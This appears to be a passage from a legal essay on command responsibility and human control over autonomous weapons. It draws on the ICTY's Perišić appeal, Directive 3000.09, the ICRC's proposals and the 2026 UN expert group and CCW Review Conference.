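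The majority reached a different conclusion about the officers in Croatia. On 2 and 3 May 1995, the Serb force there fired rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring 200. The majority held that Perišić had effective control over the Yugoslav officers responsible, because he had started disciplinary proceedings against officers lent to that force and could give its senior officers binding orders. They convicted him as a superior for failing to punish the attackers.

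ICTY's *Perisic Appeal Judgement* (2013) reversed this conviction. Perišić had told Milan Čeleketić, the Yugoslav officer in charge of the Serb force in Croatia, not to shell Zagreb. Čeleketić ignored him and obeyed Milan Martić, the president of the self-proclaimed Serb state there. In an intercepted telephone call, Perišić told the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, that Čeleketić was obeying Martić.

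The rest of the evidence was also weak. Messages from the Yugoslav army to the force in Croatia used words such as "please". Perišić did not take part in disciplinary proceedings until months after the attack, when the Serb state had collapsed and its soldiers had come under direct Yugoslav control. He could influence whether officers were promoted or had their careers ended, but the appeals judges thought it reasonable to conclude that he "could influence, but did not possess effective control over" the attackers.

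The ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Momčilo Perišić* (2013) records that the judges reversed all his convictions and ordered his release. The table compares his powers with those a software supplier might have.

| Supplier's power | Nearest equivalent in Perišić's case | Control or influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop providing updates or end the contract | Refusing requests for aid | Influence, because the drones can keep flying |
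| Recommend a setting that the army may reject | Telling Čeleketić not to shell Zagreb | Influence, because the army can ignore it |
| Change settings on the drones without approval | None | Possibly control, if a change can prevent the attack in time |
| Disable a drone in flight | None | A material ability to stop it, though there may be no hierarchy |

Perišić's power over pay and promotion depended on how other people responded to it. Čeleketić could put Martić's orders ahead of his own career, but a drone cannot choose to ignore a valid shutdown command. A supplier with a remote switch may therefore have more power over a drone than Perišić had over an officer on his payroll. A supplier that cannot change or disable its software after delivery, as Anthropic describes, would have less power over it than Perišić had over the officers' careers.

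The comparison doesn't settle whether the supplier with the switch is a superior. The supplier works under contract, outside the army's hierarchy, and may not know that a convoy is on the road. A court would have better grounds for treating its staff as superiors if they helped to run the operation, for example by deciding from hour to hour which vehicles the drones could attack. The appeals judges also warned that military leaders cannot avoid liability by subcontracting crimes to a puppet force that they control. Similarly, an army that tells a contractor which threshold to use would gain little by calling the threshold the contractor's choice.

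Suppliers may have more reason to worry about a charge of aiding and abetting. The appeals judges cleared Perišić of that charge because prosecutors had not proved that he specifically directed his aid towards crimes rather than the general war effort. Appeals judges in a later case rejected this requirement, but the tribunal refused to reconsider his acquittal, according to Detektor's *Tribunal rejects request for Perisic retrial* (2014). If other courts follow the later ruling, a supplier that keeps sending updates while knowing that they help an army commit crimes could be liable as an accomplice, even without effective control over anyone.

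### What version records would prove

A good version record would show which software each drone was running, its settings, who had changed and approved them, and when. It could also show whether the drones would have attacked without the update. If the trucks scored 0.78, the drones attacked them only because the threshold had fallen to 0.70. If they scored 0.94, the drones would have attacked them at the old threshold too. If the contractor replaced the whole model, investigators would need to run the recorded sensor data through both versions and compare the results.

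Records of earlier updates could help to establish who had authority over the software. If the contractor changed settings eleven times in a month without asking, and the drones accepted every change, that is good evidence that the contractor held power in practice. If an army official approved each change, that suggests the army held it. But in the Kordić and Čerkez case, the ICTY's trial judges warned that a signature may be purely formal or may implement somebody else's decision. An official who approves every update within ten seconds may likewise have little real authority.

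Proving what the commander knew is harder. The same judges cited a post-war ruling that a name on a distribution list may show only that someone intended the person to receive the information. It does not show that the person had any power over the matter. An unopened email about the new threshold would not prove that the commander knew about it. In Perišić's case, the appeals judges said that circumstantial evidence could establish effective control only if no other conclusion was reasonable. A log would not be enough if it was equally consistent with a commander who could restore the old version and one who lacked permission to do so.

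The Cove suggests several procedures that would produce better evidence. Before a strike, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and any warning about its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one aloud. A separate flag would mark recommendations from a recently updated model. The flag would not stop a strike or explain what the update had changed, so the commander would still have to ask. The review after each strike would record which model the unit had used.

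These procedures assume that a person approves each strike. For drones that choose their own targets, the crew could instead read out the software version and the threshold at launch. Suppose a recording shows that the commander heard at 5:30 a.m. that the threshold had been changed to 0.70 at 2 a.m., and the maintenance log shows that a technician could have restored the old version by 5:50. The commander would struggle to explain why the drones took off at 6 a.m. with the new one.

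## Meaningful human control and the rules states have proposed

At UN talks on autonomous weapons, diplomats mostly discuss "meaningful human control", a standard for weapons rather than a test of anyone's guilt. Two legal tests sound even more like the effective control that a commander must have. International courts use one to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group, and the ICC uses the other to identify the main perpetrators of a crime.

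### Four tests of control

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The basic demand is that people, usually commanders and operators, keep control over a weapon or the attack in which they use it. States have never agreed on how much control people must keep, or whether a person must be able to intervene after launch.

The law of state responsibility has its own test called effective control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held that the United States would be responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels it had armed and financed to fight Nicaragua's government, only if it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court found that the evidence did not show such control. The ICTY later preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups.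 The ICJ kept its own test in 2007, when it decided that Serbia had not committed the Srebrenica genocide through the Bosnian Serb forces.

The ICJ's test concerns people outside the state's own organs. A state is responsible for what its own soldiers do, even without proof that it controlled them. If an army's drones destroy a civilian convoy in breach of the law of war, the state may owe reparations even if a court acquits the commander on the ground that nobody could have stopped the drones. The ICJ's test would matter if the state had lent the drones to a militia.

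"Control over the crime" comes from the ICC. In 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, its judges held that the main perpetrators of a crime are those who decide whether and how it will be committed. A person can have this control by committing the crime alone, making an essential contribution to a common plan, or using someone else to carry it out. The accused must also know the facts that give them this control. An officer who deliberately sets drones to attack refugees controls the crime, but one who sends them after tanks, without knowing that refugees are coming, probably does not.

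| Test | Who must control what | What follows if control is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control in command responsibility | A superior, over the people who commit the crimes | The superior is not liable under the doctrine |
| Meaningful human control | Commanders and operators, over a weapon or an attack | Using the weapon may be unlawful, if states adopt the standard as a rule |
| Effective control in state responsibility | A state, over an operation by people outside its organs | The state does not answer for their acts, but may answer for its own failings |
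| Control over the crime | The accused, over whether and how the crime happens | The accused is not a main perpetrator, but may be liable as an accomplice or a commander |

### When a lack of control counts against the user

A lack of control has opposite effects under command responsibility and under a weapons rule. If nobody could recall the drones, that helps their commander at a criminal trial, but it would prove a breach of a rule that required a means of recall.

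A rule requiring that weapons stay controllable after launch could remove some of the incentive to buy drones without a recall button. But it would not supply the proof of effective control that a prosecution lacks. Proving that the drones were beyond anyone's reach after launch would show that the army broke the rule, but it would also give the commander a good argument that he or she lacked effective control.

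A breach of the rule would not automatically be a war crime either. The Rome Statute lists the war crimes that the ICC can try, and states must amend the list to add a weapon. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but the ICC's members did not add them to the Rome Statute until 2017. Adding breaches of a new protocol on autonomous weapons might take as long, and until then they would mainly be a matter for states and their national courts.

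### Miller's definition of meaningful human control

The United States complained at the UN talks in 2019 that the phrase "meaningful human control" was ambiguous and obscured the real problems. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, tries to make the phrase precise by defining it as the control necessary to facilitate responsible command.

Miller's starting point is that commanders do not control every pull of a trigger. They control an operation as a whole, through rules of engagement, limits on time and area, lists of protected places, and orders that reserve risky decisions for senior officers. An autonomous weapon would meet Miller's standard if its design allowed commanders to:

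- understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces
- limit, at a minimum, the time and space in which it operates
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected

This definition could easily become circular. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a commander has effective control over a drone, and a colleague replies that the drone is under meaningful human control. On Miller's definition, the reply means that the commander has the control needed for responsible command. If responsible command means effective control over one's forces, the lawyer has learned nothing about the drone.

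Miller largely avoids this circularity, because people can check the design requirements without using either term. For example, an engineer can test whether a timer works, and an investigator can check whether a log contains enough information to explain a strike.

The harder problem is deciding how much control is "necessary". Command responsibility cannot settle this, because it concerns only whether commanders used the powers they had. The commander of a drone without a radio has few powers and may have used them all. Saying that the drone should have had a radio requires a separate standard. Miller's standard is that commanders must have the controls that are necessary and reasonable to prevent violations of the law of war. This makes the definition workable, but the required level of control then depends mostly on the law of war, although Miller bases it on command responsibility.

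Miller's standard also differs from effective control. A drone with a thirty-minute timer, a fixed boundary and excellent logs would probably meet the standard even if nobody could recall it, while a drone with unreadable logs would fail even if its commander could stop it at any moment with a reliable recall button. A court therefore could not infer effective control from meaningful human control, or the reverse. Miller's standard is a sensible specification for people who design and buy weapons, but prosecutors would still have to prove what the commander could do.

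### What the UN expert group agreed in September 2026

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes the weapons it covers, affirms that the law of war applies to them, and calls for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. It lists measures for exercising that control and judgement, reducing risks over a weapon's life, and keeping people accountable.

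According to the UN transcript, the chair explained hours before the adoption that the description covers a weapon that is given a class of targets and itself selects which objects to attack. The chair distinguished this from attacking a specific group, such as a formation that the attack's planners have identified themselves. Drones that search ten square kilometres for military vehicles have been given a class of targets, so the description covers them.

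The report probably requires less control than its wording suggests. At the same session, Turkey stated for the record that it understood references to control and human judgement to set no new legal standard and not to require constant, direct control of a weapon. Italy said at the preparatory meeting that people may exercise control and judgement directly or indirectly. Other states may read the text more strictly. But if limits set before launch count as indirect control, a state could follow the report and still use drones that nobody can recall.

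In March 2026, the United States objected to the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In September, it praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. The US conceded on the wording, but the agreed meaning may be loose enough to fit its existing policy.

### Measures that states discussed and partly dropped

Earlier drafts were more specific. The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 listed practical measures that states "should" take, a weaker word than "must". The table applies the main measures to the convoy example.

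| Measure in the December draft | What it would change for the drones' commander |
|---|---|
| Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command | It would show who answers for the drones, without adding any power over them |
| Limit target types, duration, area and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own | It would give a real ability to prevent harm before launch, and a cap of one attack could save the other trucks |
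| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention | It would stop the drones from widening their search, but not stop a contractor from changing their settings |
| Make timely deactivation possible "and/or" fit a self-destruct or similar mechanism | It would give live control only if the state chose deactivation and the command worked fast enough |
| Review modifications that significantly affect targeting | It could catch a dangerous update, provided the commander learned the result before launch |
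| Provide training and understandable controls | It would make the commander's existing powers more useful |

The limits on area, duration and number of attacks would probably protect civilians more than the other measures, though a criminal court might not accept them as effective control. The measure on the chain of command would have almost no effect on the drones themselves, but it would help a prosecutor, mainly by making it easier to prove who commanded the crew.

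Negotiators dropped several of these measures. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. France said the final report lacked legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a weapon's ability to change its mission parameters, technical details of testing, and practical rules on accountability. Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on how to apply human control in practice.

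The missing review of modified systems may be the most serious loss for commanders whose software other people update. The United States said that the group had simply lacked the time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. This is plausible, because such a rule is hard to write. Treating every small correction as a new weapon would be unworkable, and if the rule covered only "significant" changes, someone would still have to decide whether a new confidence threshold was significant. That difficulty does not justify leaving the subject out of a future treaty.

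The expert group did keep a legal review of new weapons, which Turkey's statement places in paragraph 37. Such a review can stop an army from buying a drone it cannot use lawfully. But the army may complete the review years before a commander launches the drone, and the commander may never see the review.

### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, describes the directive as the foundation of the American position at the UN.

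Mako and Al-Thani say that, in practice, commanders and operators must be able to understand a weapon, and to intervene and override it when necessary. The directive is looser. Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that an operator can override as well as those that an operator cannot. An American commander could therefore launch a drone that nobody can recall and still comply with the directive, if the drone had passed the required tests and reviews.

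The directive's most useful rule for a commander is that the weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version covered only time, and the Pentagon added area in 2023.

If the mechanism works, this rule gives the commander a material ability to keep the drones away from a village or to end their mission after thirty minutes. But it requires the weapon to follow the commander's intentions without specifying what those intentions should be, so drones that search for targets over a busy road for four hours would comply if the commander intended that.

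The directive also requires engineers to retest a weapon after changes. They must repeat earlier tests to find out whether a change has broken anything (regression testing) and confirm that critical safety features have not deteriorated. If the change creates a new operating state, they must test the weapon in that state too. Senior officials may have to approve the weapon again if changes to its algorithms or intended targets fundamentally affect how an army would use it.

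These rules would catch many faulty updates, but perhaps not every dangerous one. If a contractor lowered the drones' attack threshold overnight, the timer, the boundary and the recall command would all still work, so a test of only those features would miss the change. A good test would also measure how often the drones attack by mistake.

Other parts of the directive assign responsibility more than they add control. For example, they require people who authorise or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. But even a careful commander can control a drone only if it responds to commands. The directive is also a national policy that the Pentagon can revise, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

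### The ICRC's bans and limits

According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC and the UN called in August for states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The ICRC wants a treaty containing both bans.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is close to existing law. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a paragraph that forbids the use of autonomous weapons when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The ICRC says this puts into practice the old prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. An attack can therefore already be unlawful if a lack of control means that nobody can limit its effects. But a weapon's effects may be limited even if nobody can recall it, as with a precisely programmed computer worm.

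A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would prevent some weapons from being deployed, which protects civilians better than a recall button that might fail. It would not give commanders a new way to stop the weapons that remain lawful, and it works only if testing reveals that a weapon is unpredictable.

The ban on targeting people would cover weapons triggered by a person's presence and weapons whose target profile represents people. The ICRC argues that such weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and that police forces and criminals might acquire them too. This is a strong argument, but the ban would probably not have saved the convoy, because the drones' target profile represented vehicles rather than the people inside them.

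A third ICRC proposal, which applies more directly to the convoy, would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only because of how an army uses them, and that use can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to ordinary service before a strike. Earlier drafts contained a similar restriction, but negotiators had removed it by July 2026.

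With this restriction, a commander could not send drones after every truck that might be carrying ammunition. The software could still misidentify a refugee's truck as military, as it did in the convoy example, but a profile limited to tanks should make that error less likely. The restriction would reduce the number of civilian objects that look like targets, and would do so before launch, when the commander has the most control.

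Since 2021, the ICRC has also called for human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. Of all its proposals, this one would add the most to a commander's control while a weapon is operating. It would also require armies to give up the most, because it would restrict both drones that fly under jamming and automatic missile defences.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose the form of control. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. India called the agreed elements a balanced foundation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said the expert group's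 work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

Mako and Al-Thani report three recurring American arguments: the law of war already requires human judgement where it matters most, for example in telling soldiers from civilians; fixed standards of control could put an army at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them; and people remain accountable for the weapons in any case. The US adds that the right amount of human input varies, since a ship under attack by drones may need less than a loitering munition over a city.

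The point about variation is a good one, because a treaty that required constant manual control would rule out defences that many states regard as essential. But the December draft instead referred to "context-appropriate" judgement and control, and it allowed a self-destruct mechanism in place of live deactivation. The American objection therefore applies better to the strictest campaigners than to the text that states were negotiating.

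The argument that people remain accountable is weaker. A criminal court must still ask what a commander could have done, even if the state has declared the commander responsible for a drone. Mako and Al-Thani themselves conclude that the flexible American standard may become "more formal than substantive" without safeguards such as minimum review procedures.

States that want a treaty argue that existing law leaves too much to interpretation. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine international law. South Africa said that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would be hard to justify after more than a decade of talks. Switzerland wanted a binding treaty but was open to combining it with political commitments. France would have accepted a negotiating mandate but recognised that others might not.

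The two sides disagree more about who decides what human control means than about whether humans should control these weapons. On effective control, the states that want a treaty have the better case. Existing law prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, and it requires commanders to use the powers they have. But it does not clearly require an army to buy drones with a recall button or a cap on the number of attacks. A treaty could require these features, which would give commanders more power to prevent crimes. A treaty that only repeated the phrase "human control" would leave their power about the same.

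Support for negotiations grew before the Review Conference. In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called an earlier draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Of these, 66 were parties to the Convention, just over half of its 128 members. By the middle of the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

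The Convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough to secure a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026, a day late. JURIST reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. A group of seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pressed for a binding protocol, while the US favoured voluntary norms.

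The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise of two more years of drafting. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start treaty negotiations immediately. The decision adds no requirement for a recall command or a time limit, so it does not change what a commander must be able to do with a weapon today.

The drafters can still restore the measures dropped in September, but the wording will matter. If they restore the December clause on deactivation with its "and/or", a state could comply by fitting its drones with a two-hour self-destruct timer, leaving the commander no way to save a convoy that drove into the area after ninety minutes.
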